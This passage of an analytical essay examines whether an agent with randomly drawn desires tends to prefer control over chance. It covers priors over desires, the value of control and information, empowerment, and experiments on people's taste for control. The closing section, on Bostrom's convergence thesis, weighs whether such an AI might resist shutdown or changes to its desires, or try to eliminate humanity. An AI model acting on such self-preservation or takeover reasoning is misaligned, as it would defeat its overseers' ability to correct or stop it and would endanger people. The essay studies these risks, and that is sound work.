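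The formula also implies that the sure act's advantage shrinks towards zero as the results of each gamble become more alike, with c approaching 1. If c is 0.5 for each gamble on the three-act menu and there is no correlation between acts, the sure act is best 35.1 per cent of the time, the two-way gamble 33.0 per cent and the four-way gamble 31.9 per cent. So an observer has to know which worlds Sia regards as similar before he can tell which of her acts leaves less to chance in a way that affects her choices.

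Values also can't be independent with the same spread at every level of detail. Suppose the observer draws an independent value with standard deviation σ for every finely described world. The value of a coarser world that groups four equally likely fine ones then has a standard deviation of σ/2, and the value of one that groups a hundred has σ/10. To describe the decision coarsely, he must use different spreads for different worlds, even though he set out to treat all worlds the same.

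Extra detail also changes how often Sia prefers Later to Coin, but it can't take the figure below one half, because the observer still treats each desire function and its reflection alike. If each outcome Sia could pick divides into four independent variants that she can't choose between, and the coin's outcomes stay whole, she prefers Later 63.4 per cent of the time. If only the coin's outcomes divide, the figure is 73.2 per cent.

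### What ignorance can justify

An observer who knows nothing about Sia might hope to avoid all this by appealing to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the principle is invalid in general and that arguments about the likely goals of AI systems misuse it. They say that coins and dice seem to confirm it only because people have designed them to land evenly. They add that the principle can give any event a probability of one half if someone divides the possibilities into the event happening and not happening.

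One of the paradoxes they cite is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread our confidence evenly over edge lengths, the probability that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. But if we spread it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, the probability that the same cube has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre is one eighth. These are the same event, since a cube with an edge of 1 centimetre has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre.

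Desires raise the same problem. With Sia's value for each world between 0 and 1, the observer could spread his confidence evenly over the value itself, over its square root, or over its square. In each case he draws every world independently, but the results differ:

| What he spreads evenly between 0 and 1 | She prefers a sure world to a fair coin | She prefers a choice of two to a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
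| Square root of D(W) | 45.9% | 66.7% |
| D(W) | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Square of D(W) | 52.8% | 73.1% |

Sia evaluates acts by their expected utility, which is an average of D(W) and not of its root or square. This doesn't tell the observer how likely she is to value a given world at 0.9, so it isn't a reason to favour D(W) over its root or square.

Tarsney's symmetry condition is weaker than the principle of indifference usually is, since it doesn't single out any distribution. The observer must only treat all outcomes alike. But the resulting probabilities still depend on how the observer lists the outcomes. If the list is a and b, and Sia is never indifferent, each has a probability of 1/2 of being her favourite. If the observer divides b into two versions and applies the condition to the longer list, the probability for a falls to 1/3. Tarsney accepts that many predictions will require substantive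 information about the process that generates an agent's goals.

Belrose and Pope explain that the philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but restrict it. If one quantity explains another, he says, we should apply the principle only to the first and calculate the probabilities of the second from it. For example, if a machine in the factory sets the edge length and the volume follows, we should spread our confidence evenly over edge lengths.

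This restriction counts against treating the values Sia assigns to different worlds as independent. She seems unlikely to have a separate, unexplained attitude to every complete way things might turn out. If her attitudes come from tastes for certain features, such as a particular prize or the thrill of a coin toss, the observer should spread his confidence over those tastes. Worlds that share a feature will then have correlated values, as in the formula that combined r and c.

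Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, and they doubt that goals would qualify under it anyway. They prefer the view that saying a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour, which makes the behaviour more basic than the goal. If they are right, an observer who is ignorant of a system's goals should start from whatever produces its behaviour, not from a prior over desires.

### Giving simpler goals more weight

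Another way to choose a prior is to give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. An agent who wants as many paperclips as possible would then be more probable than one with a long list of unrelated likes and dislikes. This also deals with the readers' objection to independence, because a short rule can't specify a separate value for every world and usually assigns similar values to similar worlds.

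An example from Belrose and Pope's essay gives some support to unequal weights, although they use it for another purpose. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong. If all such functions were equally likely, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities is an unreliable way to predict what training produces. Some readers replied that the count should give more weight to simple functions, because more settings of a network's internal parameters produce them.

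"Simple" is hard to define, because a goal that takes one word to describe in one language may take a page in another. Belrose and Pope consider a language that gives the shortest descriptions to the most likely hypotheses. Simpler goals are more probable in that language, but only because "simple" now means "likely", and an observer would have to know which goals are likely before constructing the language. A reader of the essay raised a different problem. An instruction to pick a goal at random is itself short, so a preference for short descriptions might lead back to a long list of arbitrary goals.

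We can say something about how such a prior would affect the two claims without settling on a language. A goal and its opposite often have descriptions of about the same length, such as "have as many paperclips as possible" and "have as few paperclips as possible". If the observer gives every goal the same weight as its opposite, he also treats every desire function and its reflection alike, at least as far as Sia's preferences are concerned. She then prefers each of two one-off acts equally often, apart from ties, and prefers Later at least as often as Coin. These results may hold only roughly in a language that needs an extra symbol to reverse a goal. Such a prior doesn't support the argument from magnitude in the same way, because that argument requires independent values and short rules don't produce them.

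### The sturdier claim

The later-choice claim is the more robust of the two because either of two symmetries can support it. The exchange argument works if the observer treats the worlds alike, even if their values are skewed or correlated. The reflection argument works if he treats opposite desires alike, even if he expects stronger feelings about some worlds than others. Rare prizes undermine only the reflection argument and uneven detail undermines only the exchange argument, so the claim still holds when just one of these problems is present.

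An observer can still reject the claim if he gives up both. Suppose he thinks that each of the two outcomes Sia could pick has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10 to her and is otherwise worth 0. He thinks that either outcome of the coin is worth about 1. The four values are independent and all have a mean of 1, but there is an 81 per cent chance that she prefers the coin, because that is the chance that both outcomes she could pick are worth 0. This observer claims to know a lot about how Sia's feelings about picking differ from her feelings about chance, so his prior hardly expresses ignorance.

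The general predictability claim has no comparable support. It requires counting worlds in a way that reflects what Sia cares about, and it can fail if the sure acts resemble each other or if good worlds are rare. It holds on every prior only in a decision like Certain and Uncertain Acts, where Sia has a sure act for each possible result of the gamble and doesn't care how the result comes about.

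## How is this related to the value of control?

The later-choice claim is about how often Sia would rather settle a matter herself than leave it to chance. The value of control is a related idea from decision analysis, the use of models to help people and firms choose. It is how much a client whose wants are known would gain by settling something that would otherwise be left to chance. In the opening tree with two worlds, suppose D(a) is 10 and D(b) is 4. Then Coin is worth 7 and Later is worth 10, so control of the coin is worth 3 to Sia.

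Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay an imaginary wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. They cite a 1990 paper by James Matheson for the idea. An analyst calculates it by subtracting what the decision is worth without the wizard from what it is worth with him. Sia has no money in the model, so for her the value of control is a difference in expected utility.

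### Knowing the weather and choosing it

The wizard's counterpart, the clairvoyant, can say how a variable will turn out but can't change it. The value of information is the most a decision maker should pay the clairvoyant.

Suppose a picnic is worth 100 to a host if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet. Staying in is worth 40 whatever the weather, and the probability of rain is 1/2. Without a forecast, she should hold the picnic, which is worth 50 on average. With a perfect forecast, she would hold it on a dry day and stay in on a wet one, for an average of 70. If she controlled the weather, she would make the day dry and get 100. Information is therefore worth 20 to her and control is worth 50.

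In general, let u(A, x) be the utility of act A when the variable takes the value x. Then the three situations are worth

No help: max over A of Σ P(x) · u(A, x)

Forecast: Σ P(x) · [max over A of u(A, x)]

Control: max over x and A of u(A, x)

With a forecast, she can choose the best act for each kind of weather and then average over the weather. With control, she chooses the weather too, so she doesn't need to average. Having control is worth at least as much as having a forecast, which is worth at least as much as having neither.

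The forecast is useful only because the host can choose to stay in. If she has promised to hold the picnic whatever happens, the forecast is worth nothing to her, while control of the weather is still worth 50. Similarly, once Sia takes Coin, she has nothing left to decide, so she gains nothing by learning how the coin will land. The later-choice claim is therefore about control rather than information.

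A forecast or a wizard may be imperfect. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, the host can expect 60, so it is worth 10. If it is right 60 per cent of the time or less, she does at least as well by ignoring it. A machine that raised the chance of a dry day from 50 to 70 per cent would be worth as much to her as a perfect forecast. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats observing and controlling as the same general kind of intervention, which can vary in quality.

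The forecast can't be worth less than no help, because free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises it. This theorem is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, and it holds because the agent can always ignore what she learns. Tarsney makes a closely related point about sets of lotteries. With the information, Sia can still have any lottery she could have had without it, because she can plan to act the same way whatever she hears. So free information never reduces her power on his first definition.

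The theorem assumes that what Sia hears doesn't depend on what she is going to do. In Pay for Ignorance, she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction that does depend on this, so the case isn't a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem also assumes that she doesn't mind knowing. Someone who hates to learn the end of a film in advance has a reason to avoid hearing it, even if it's free.

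### What the wizard changes

Shachter and Heckerman explain a condition on the value of control using a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs, in which a man uses a monkey's paw to wish for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The man wanted an intervention that would affect his happiness only by making him richer, but the one he got also affected his family. Matheson and Matheson call an intervention "pure" if it has no such side effects.

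In the two-world version of the opening tree, replacing the coin with Sia's own choice gives her control and changes nothing else, but in the four-world version it also changes how she gets the outcome. The umpire, for example, would lose 5 by making the decision herself. The later-choice claim for four worlds is in effect about how often control is still worth having when it may have side effects.

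Setting a variable also differs from learning that it has a good value. Being able to choose to pay no income tax makes someone better off, but if she learns that she will pay none, she may well have lost her job. Shachter and Heckerman call the gain from learning a variable's value the value of revelation. They prove that it equals the value of control if nothing else in the model influences the variable. The coin in the two-world model meets this condition. If Sia has values of 10 and 4 and hears that the coin will give her a, her expected utility rises from 7 to 10, just as it would if she set the coin herself.

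When other things influence a variable, Shachter and Heckerman let the wizard choose how the variable depends on them, because control over its value alone can be too limited. In their example, a firm must use a forecast to decide how much stock to order before it knows demand. Fixing the forecast at "high demand" would be worthless, since the firm would learn nothing from it. The wizard could instead change how the forecast depends on demand, and at best make it perfectly accurate. Control of the forecast would then be worth exactly as much as clairvoyance about demand.

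### Control worth having and control within reach

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define positive value of control in a similar way. An agent has a decision to make, and some other variable X follows a fixed rule, possibly with an element of chance. Control of X has positive value if

best expected utility with X's rule fixed < best expected utility if the agent also chooses X's rule

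Everitt and colleagues ask when an analyst can tell from a diagram, without any probabilities or utilities, that control is worthless. The diagram has arrows from causes to effects and from whatever the agent observes to her decision. The analyst first deletes the arrows from observations that can't help the agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that control of X can have positive value exactly when a chain of arrows in the remaining diagram leads from X to her utility. They also prove that knowing X can be valuable exactly when she could learn something from it about the utility at stake in her decision that she can't learn from her other observations.

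"Can" means that control would be valuable for some choice of numbers. In the two-world tree, arrows lead from the coin to the outcome and then to Sia's utility, so as far as the diagram shows, she could gain from control. Whether she does gain depends on whether D(a) and D(b) differ, and an observer can use a prior over her desires to work out how likely that is.

Control can also be valuable when it isn't available. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and gets its reward from the user's clicks. It would gain from setting the opinions the user had before seeing any posts, but it can change only the opinions the user has afterwards. They say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can affect its utility through that variable. In a diagram, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the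 variable to the utility. They suggest removing the incentive to influence opinions by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user.

This is close to Gallow's distinction between what would be valuable for Sia to have and what it would be rational for her to pursue, but not the same. An incentive of this kind concerns a decision's effect through a single variable, and the decision may have other effects that matter more to the agent.

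### What control is worth on average

An observer who doesn't know Sia's desires can average the value of control over his prior. Suppose a chance event picks one of n equally likely outcomes, and her values for them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such values is n/(n + 1) on average, while the chance event is worth 1/2. If Sia cares only about which outcome she gets, then

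average value of control = n/(n + 1) − 1/2

This is 1/6 of the scale for two outcomes, 1/4 for three and about 0.41 for ten, and it never reaches 1/2. The figures are the same for a biased chance event, since any weighted average of her values has a mean of 1/2.

The average gain from taking Later instead of Coin is also 1/6 in the four-world tree, where Later is worth 2/3 on average and Coin 1/2. Yet she prefers Later only 70.8 per cent of the time in that tree, and always in the two-world tree. With two worlds, her gain from choosing for herself is always between 0 and 1/2, whereas with four she can gain or lose almost the whole scale.

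Two priors can also give the same average gain but differ in how often Sia prefers control. In the earlier example, where each world is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average gain in the four-world tree is 0.09 whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. But agents who are hard to please (p = 0.1) prefer the later choice only slightly more often than the coin, while agents who are easy to please (p = 0.9) prefer it much more often. A hard-to-please agent usually gains 1 when she prefers the later choice, but only 1/2 when she prefers the coin.

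When there are more outcomes to control, the two kinds of agent also differ in how much control is worth to them. Control over ten outcomes is worth 0.55 on average when good outcomes are rare, but only 0.10 when bad outcomes are rare.

Unlike the percentages, all these amounts depend on the scale. Suppose the observer rescales each desire function so that the better of a and b is worth 1 and the other 0. Control over a fair coin is then worth 1/2 to every agent who isn't indifferent. The average of 1/6 comes from a scale on which some agents have much less at stake than others.

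### Paying for control

The amounts matter once control has a price. In the two-world tree, Later beats a fair coin by half the gap between D(a) and D(b), so if it costs a fee of k on the same scale, Sia takes it only if the gap is greater than 2k. Under the uniform prior, for any k up to 1/2,

probability that she pays = (1 − 2k)²

This falls below one half once k exceeds about 0.146. In the four-world tree, the corresponding formula is

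probability that she pays = 17/24 − k − k² + 4k³/3 + k⁴/3

| Fee | Two worlds | Four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70.8% |
| 0.05 | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.10 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.15 | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 41.8% |

A fee of 1/6 equals the average value of control, but only 44.4 per cent of agents would pay it in the two-world tree. In the four-world tree, an agent is more likely than not to pay any fee below about 0.183. To use either formula, the observer has to know that the fee costs Sia k, and so must already know something about her desires.

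An agent may have to take a risk, rather than pay a fee, to get more options. Tarsney describes an agent who can accept a smaller set of lotteries or take a chance on getting a larger one, with probability p of ending up with an outcome she dislikes. Suppose the smaller set contains only a fair coin flip between a and b, the larger set lets her choose freely between them, and the bad outcome is worth 0. If she values one of a and b at 10 and the other at 4, the coin flip is worth 7 to her and taking the chance is worth (1 − p) × 10, so she accepts any risk below 3 in 10.

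If D(a) and D(b) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, she takes the risk whenever the smaller value is less than 1 − 2p times the larger. The ratio of the smaller value to the larger is also uniform between 0 and 1, so she takes the risk with probability 1 − 2p. When the chance of the bad outcome is one in four, half of agents take the risk.

Tarsney's general result is that if the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, every agent who isn't indifferent to everything will accept a small enough risk to get the larger set. The risk must be tiny for an agent who would gain very little from the larger set and dreads the bad outcome, so the result doesn't identify any level of risk that all agents would accept. If the larger set merely includes the smaller one and something more, some agents will accept a risk and others won't accept any.

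Tarsney offers this as part of his answer to a remark in Gallow's paper. Gallow says that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is valuable by definition. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also valuable, Gallow says, if they come without a sacrifice, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will have both. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but replies that they also show that an agent may give something up, or run a risk, to be in a more powerful position.

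Nobody would give up much for candles they have no use for, so this is a fair answer to the charge that the point is trivial. It doesn't answer Gallow's other point, that we can't say what Sia will do without considering what she would have to give up.

### Predictable or controllable?

Some measures of control don't involve desires. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one called empowerment, which is the most information, in bits, that an agent's later observations can give about her acts. If she can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, an onlooker who sees the outcome can tell which act she chose, and her empowerment is one bit. With four outcomes it is two bits. If every act leads to the same prospects, her empowerment is zero.

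Gallow's argument about one-off decisions uses the magnitude of an act, which also doesn't depend on desires but measures how predictable the act's outcome is. The table compares the two measures with the average worth of each situation to Sia under a uniform prior. In the last row, she presses one of two buttons, each of which gives its own outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other button's outcome 10 per cent of the time.

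| Situation | Magnitude of her act | Empowerment | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sure outcome | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| A fair coin | 0.71 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| A choice of two sure outcomes | 1 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| A choice of two unreliable buttons | 0.91 | 0.53 bits | 0.63 |

The sure outcome is completely predictable, but Sia has no control over it, and on average it is worth no more to her than the coin. The unreliable buttons are less predictable than the sure outcome but worth more to her. They also give her four fifths of the gain from perfect control with only about half a bit of empowerment, so empowerment doesn't measure how much she gains.

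The amount of control each option gives the agent also doesn't reliably predict which one she will prefer. With five outcomes, Tarsney's Remove option, which lets her rule one out, gives her 0.32 bits of control. Boost, which lets her make one more likely, gives her 0.19 bits. But under a uniform prior, she is more likely to choose Boost.

Empowerment also depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. If Sia can decide which of 1,024 sheep to count first, and she observes which one it is, she has ten bits of empowerment. She may care far more about being able to decide whether she gets a or b, which is only one bit.

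Many events can be predicted but not controlled. A sailor can look up the times of next month's tides to within a few minutes but can't change them. Gallow suggests that if Sia is novel and disruptive enough, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. The world might then be more predictable without her, but she would no longer have any control over what happened.

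## Do people want control for its own sake?

In the two-world version of the opening tree, Sia can want control only as a means to the outcome she prefers. In the four-world version she may also want it for its own sake or, like the umpire, want to be rid of it. Random desires make these two attitudes equally likely. People's desires aren't random, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure whether people tend to like or dislike control itself.

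Whether people want control for its own sake is hard to measure because control is nearly always useful. Someone who insists on choosing her own investments may just like choosing. But she may also be overconfident about her own judgement, want to be able to change course if her needs change, or resent having another person decide for her. An experimenter who wants to learn about the choice between Later and Coin has to rule out these other three reasons.

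### Slot machines with changing prizes

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, tested whether people prefer situations in which their choices make more difference. They use "instrumental divergence" to mean how much the available acts differ in the probabilities they give to outcomes. This use is unrelated to Gallow's title, which plays on "instrumental convergence".

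In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates played four imaginary slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Two of the machines gave a green token 70 per cent of the time and a red one 30 per cent of the time. The other two had the same odds but gave blue instead of green. Before each block of six plays, the participant chose a "room" containing two of the machines. In some rooms the two machines were identical, so the divergence was zero and it didn't matter which one she played. In the others, one machine gave mostly green tokens and the other mostly blue.

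The divergence of these mixed rooms was 0.7 bits. If someone plays both machines equally often, an onlooker can tell which machine she used from a green or blue token but not from a red one, and so gets one bit of information 70 per cent of the time. In this case the room's empowerment is also 0.7 bits.

In the main comparison, every machine had the same expected payout, and every room had the same outcome entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. Participants chose the high-divergence room significantly more than half the time (t(23) = 5.00, p < 0.001). The effect size was 1.02, so the average departure from an even split was about as large as the standard deviation between participants.

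Participants in the first experiment might just have wanted to see more colours. To check this, Mistry and Liljeholm ran a second experiment with another 24 undergraduates, in which a computer played one of the two rooms on offer by alternating between that room's machines. Participants chose the high-divergence room more often when they would play it themselves than when the computer would (effect size 0.49). When the computer would play it, their choices did not differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.914). They also preferred to play for themselves more strongly when both rooms had high divergence than when both had none (effect size 0.45).

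Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that control may have intrinsic value, but their participants also had a practical reason to want it. The values of the tokens changed every four blocks on average, always after the participant had committed to a room. Suppose blue tokens become worth $1, green $2 and red $3. The green machines then pay an average of $2.30 a play and the blue machines $1.60. A participant in a mixed room can keep to the green machine and earn $2.30. A zero-divergence room has either two green machines or two blue ones, so a participant who couldn't foresee which would be better could expect only $1.95 there. A computer alternating between the machines in a mixed room also averages $1.95.

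Someone who cared only about her winnings would therefore have a reason to prefer a mixed room that she played herself, and no reason to prefer any of the other arrangements to another. Mistry and Liljeholm found this pattern. The mixed room is like Later, because it gives her the better of two machines instead of the average.

The same problem affects their suggestion that participants gave up money for control. In some blocks, participants showed no significant preference between the zero-divergence room, which had an expected value of $2.30, and the mixed room, which had one of $1.95. But $1.95 is the average of the mixed room's two machines, and a participant who used only the better one could expect $2.30 there too.

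The earnings support Mistry and Liljeholm's interpretation. Participants earned hardly more in the mixed rooms of the main comparison ($10.84 on average, against $10.72), so large winnings can't have taught them to prefer these rooms. The money was also imaginary. Mistry and Liljeholm changed the token values to imitate changing appetites, such as wanting water after a meal and food a few hours later, and they acknowledge that with fixed values the preference might have been weaker or absent.

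### Giving up money to stay in charge

Other researchers have asked how much money people will give up for control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet $20 either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Before participants knew they would be choosing between bets, they previewed each question and estimated how likely they or their partner were to get it right.

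If participants had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves half the time. Following their own estimates would have raised this to 56.3 per cent, which shows some overconfidence. They bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of 813 choices. The gap was wider when the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, with 65.8 per cent of bets on themselves compared with the 53.8 per cent their estimates implied. The published version, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), reports a larger overall gap, with 64.9 per cent of bets on themselves against a predicted 56.4. Both versions estimate that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

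Many participants were indifferent to control, which the average doesn't show. In the working paper, Owens and colleagues could infer a consistent price for control for 69 participants. By the more cautious of their two methods, 18 would pay to bet on themselves, 6 would pay to avoid it, and 45 would pay for neither.

Some participants may have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partner. When Owens and colleagues gave them more information about the partner and the difficulty of his question, the overall share of bets on themselves fell almost exactly into line with their estimates. But the average price that individuals would pay didn't fall, so the evidence is mixed. The experiment also differs from the opening tree, because a participant who bets on herself depends on her own performance but doesn't get to choose whether she wins.

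Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran an experiment in which skill played no part. Each of 69 "principals" could keep the right to run a project or hand it to an "agent". Whoever ran it chose between two versions of the project and picked an effort level, a number that set the probability of success and had a cost. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

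Each option amounts to a lottery. In one example, keeping control pays the principal 195 points if the project succeeds and 75 if it fails, while handing it over pays 190 or 100. Bartling and colleagues later asked the principals what guaranteed payment each lottery was worth to them, without saying where the lotteries came from. If the principals had cared only about the payoffs, the two lotteries in each pair should have been worth the same. On average, they valued the lottery from handing over control 16.7 per cent more, so they had been accepting worse lotteries to stay in charge. Of the principals, 83 per cent valued the lotteries from handing over control more, and 16 per cent valued them less. When Bartling and colleagues doubled the stakes, the value of control roughly doubled too.

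Bartling and colleagues also let participants pay to roll the dice that settled their payoffs, and 91 per cent of the principals would pay nothing. Most of them evidently wanted to make the decision and had no interest in just rolling the dice. But a principal who gave up the decision also became subject to someone else's, and the researchers say their experiment can't separate the value of having control from the dislike of being subordinate.

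People may pay for control largely because they dislike having others affect their outcomes. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoffs. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found that people who valued decision rights for their own sake also tended to prefer self-determination and, when the decision involved losses, non-interference.

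Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used computer algorithms instead of human delegates. Fifty participants tried to pick the better of two shapes, with £10 at stake each time. No rule predicted which shape was better, so they were right half the time. They could instead pay an algorithm to pick, knowing its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better option on half the trials, but participants delegated on only about 29 per cent. When delegating was better, they still chose for themselves 47 per cent of the time with gains at stake and 48 per cent with losses. When choosing for themselves was better, they delegated only about 5 per cent of the time.

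Participants thought they were right about 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that participants would give up £2.50 of expected value to keep a choice about gains, and £3.53 to keep one about losses. This correction for overconfidence is rougher than Owens and colleagues' because it relies on a single estimate from each person at the end of the study.

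The result for losses contrasts with a finding by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but not with losses. The two results are compatible, because someone may pay to make a decision and still be no happier with what she gets.

### When there is nothing to gain by choosing

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, came closest to separating the desire for control itself from the desire for what control brings. They first looked for two lotteries that a participant valued equally. One always gave a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which they adjusted over ten choices to match the participant's valuation of the first. They then estimated how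 much the participant would pay to choose between the two lotteries instead of letting another participant choose.

Someone who doesn't mind which lottery she gets, and who cares only about outcomes, should pay nothing to choose between them. Among 1,422 people online, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. The average price was 67 points, about 5 per cent of the fixed lottery's value, but the median was only 12 points. A minority with strong feelings accounts for much of the average.

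The method depends on finding lotteries that are equally good. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 49 per cent of participants whose first-stage choices were most consistent. Their average price was 76 points, and 21.8 per cent of them would pay to avoid choosing. A repeat of the experiment in a university laboratory, with higher stakes, gave similar results.

In another version, a coin toss replaced the other participant. This is nearly the same as the opening tree when Sia is indifferent between a and b. The average price participants would pay to choose fell by half but was still significantly above zero, and 46.7 per cent would pay something. So a dislike of having another person decide can explain only part of the average premium in the main version.

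The table shows which of the other reasons could explain a preference for control in each experiment.

| Experiment | Who or what decides otherwise | Overconfidence | Keeping options open | Dislike of another person's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistry and Liljeholm | A computer, in the second experiment | No | Yes | No |
| Owens and colleagues | A partner's answer | Mostly excluded | No | Yes |
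| Bartling and colleagues | Another person | No | No | Yes |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | An algorithm | Partly excluded | No | Mostly excluded |
| Freundt and colleagues, main version | Another person | No | No | Yes |
| Freundt and colleagues, coin version | A coin toss | No | No | No |

Even the coin version can be interpreted in two ways. Participants may like choosing, or they may dislike turning two definite options into a random mixture. Freundt and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that a taste for autonomy may make people dislike such mixtures. They also point to an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which 29 per cent of people were willing to pay to have a coin choose between two lotteries for them.

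### From people to an agent with unknown desires

These results support modelling human decisions with four worlds instead of two. In the main version of Freundt and colleagues' experiment, about four in five participants put a price, positive or negative, on who chose between two lotteries they valued equally. Some of those prices may be noise, but a model that records only which lottery a person gets would leave out something many people care about.

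Findings about people are a weaker guide to what Sia wants. An observer could include people's tendency to favour control in his prior by adding a small bonus to both of her values for picking. In the four-world tree with uniform draws, she prefers Later 70.8 per cent of the time. A bonus of 0.05 raises this to 75.6 per cent, while a penalty of 0.05 lowers it to 65.6 per cent. If the bonus and the penalty are equally likely, the figure is 70.6 per cent. If they occur as often as positive and negative prices did among Freundt and colleagues' participants, it is 72.0 per cent.

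So a mild taste for control that follows the human pattern would add only about one percentage point. The size of the bonus is illustrative, because points in an experiment can't be converted to Sia's scale.

Whether the observer should add a bonus depends on where the human taste for control comes from. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate that people have come to find choice rewarding because what they choose usually suits them better than what others choose for them. They also suggest that valuing what we obtain by our own actions helps us learn which actions to repeat. An agent whose desires arose in a similar way might acquire a similar taste, but an observer who knows nothing about Sia's desires doesn't know whether they arose that way. The 1,422 participants also share a biology and much of their upbringing, so they are closer to a single observation of what agents in general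 want than to 1,422 independent ones.

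## What does the argument predict about advanced AI?

Gallow ends by asking whether his results support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He thinks they give some reason to worry but fall well short of that claim.

Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, but Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology would generally make the future more predictable. Improving Sia's mind may make it less predictable, because she can't know in advance what an improved version of herself would choose. If so, this lean counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, which is on Bostrom's list.

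That last step is doubtful. A weak chess player who could borrow a champion's skill for one game couldn't predict her own moves, but she could expect to like the result. The argument from magnitude holds an act's probabilities fixed while Sia's desires vary. But if Sia keeps her desires when she is improved, the probabilities depend on those desires, because she will steer towards the worlds she likes. Enhancement is then more like Later than like Coin, so the later-choice claim counts in its favour.

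Gallow argues that Sia need not prefer a world without people, even though people are hard to predict. Such a world might not be more predictable, and even if it were, a plan to remove people might not be predictable, because its course would depend on how they responded. His model takes the struggle into account as well as its outcome. If people could respond in four equally likely ways, each leading to different histories, the plan's magnitude would be at most 0.5, however predictable the world became afterwards.

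The lean towards later choices is also hard to apply. People might end Sia's choices by shutting her down, but other agents also force decisions on her, so she might face fewer choices without them. As the roulette example showed, she may risk her existence to get more choices. The lean towards keeping her desires suggests a more direct conflict, since Sia may resist people who want to shut her down and change what she wants. But they may be useful to her in other ways, depending on her desires.

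Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely", and illustrates this with an example about picking a number up to a billion. Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to do either. If she had a billion equally likely options and a bias made one of them a thousand times more likely, its probability would still be only about one in a million.

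However, the example is about single options, and many options could end in the same catastrophe. If a tenth of the billion options did, the probability of catastrophe would be one in ten even without any lean. Gallow told a reader that even if the lean did favour eliminating other agents, we should think it very unlikely that Sia would try. That doesn't follow from the size of the lean alone, because the probability also depends on how many of her options involve eliminating them.

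He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, because for most items on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. Such decisions alone don't refute Bostrom's claim, which is about a wide range of situations rather than all of them.

### Plans and first steps

The main objection to the draft is the reader's point, described earlier, about plans a million steps long. Even if an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology. Gallow had already said that such plans are more numerous but less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect was larger.

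The reader suggested asking instead whether Sia is more likely to start by improving technology than by taking any other first step. They expected most random agents to gain power early and use it later. In their example, a list of numbers describes the state of the world, and Sia's desires are drawn at random from a Gaussian process over whole histories.

The reader also described a version in which neither of Gallow's effects applies. Everything is deterministic, and Sia has the same number of actions whether or not she improves her technology. The improvement only increases the amount by which an edit changes a number, from 0.01 to 0.1.

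Whether this version favours technology depends on whether Sia's values for different histories are independent. If they are, every complete plan is equally likely to be best. Improving technology leads to as many plans as any other first step, so she has no bias towards it, and larger edits are no advantage. Larger edits become an advantage if she values similar worlds similarly, as she would under the reader's Gaussian process. They then let her choose among substantially different worlds, rather than among many versions of nearly the same one.

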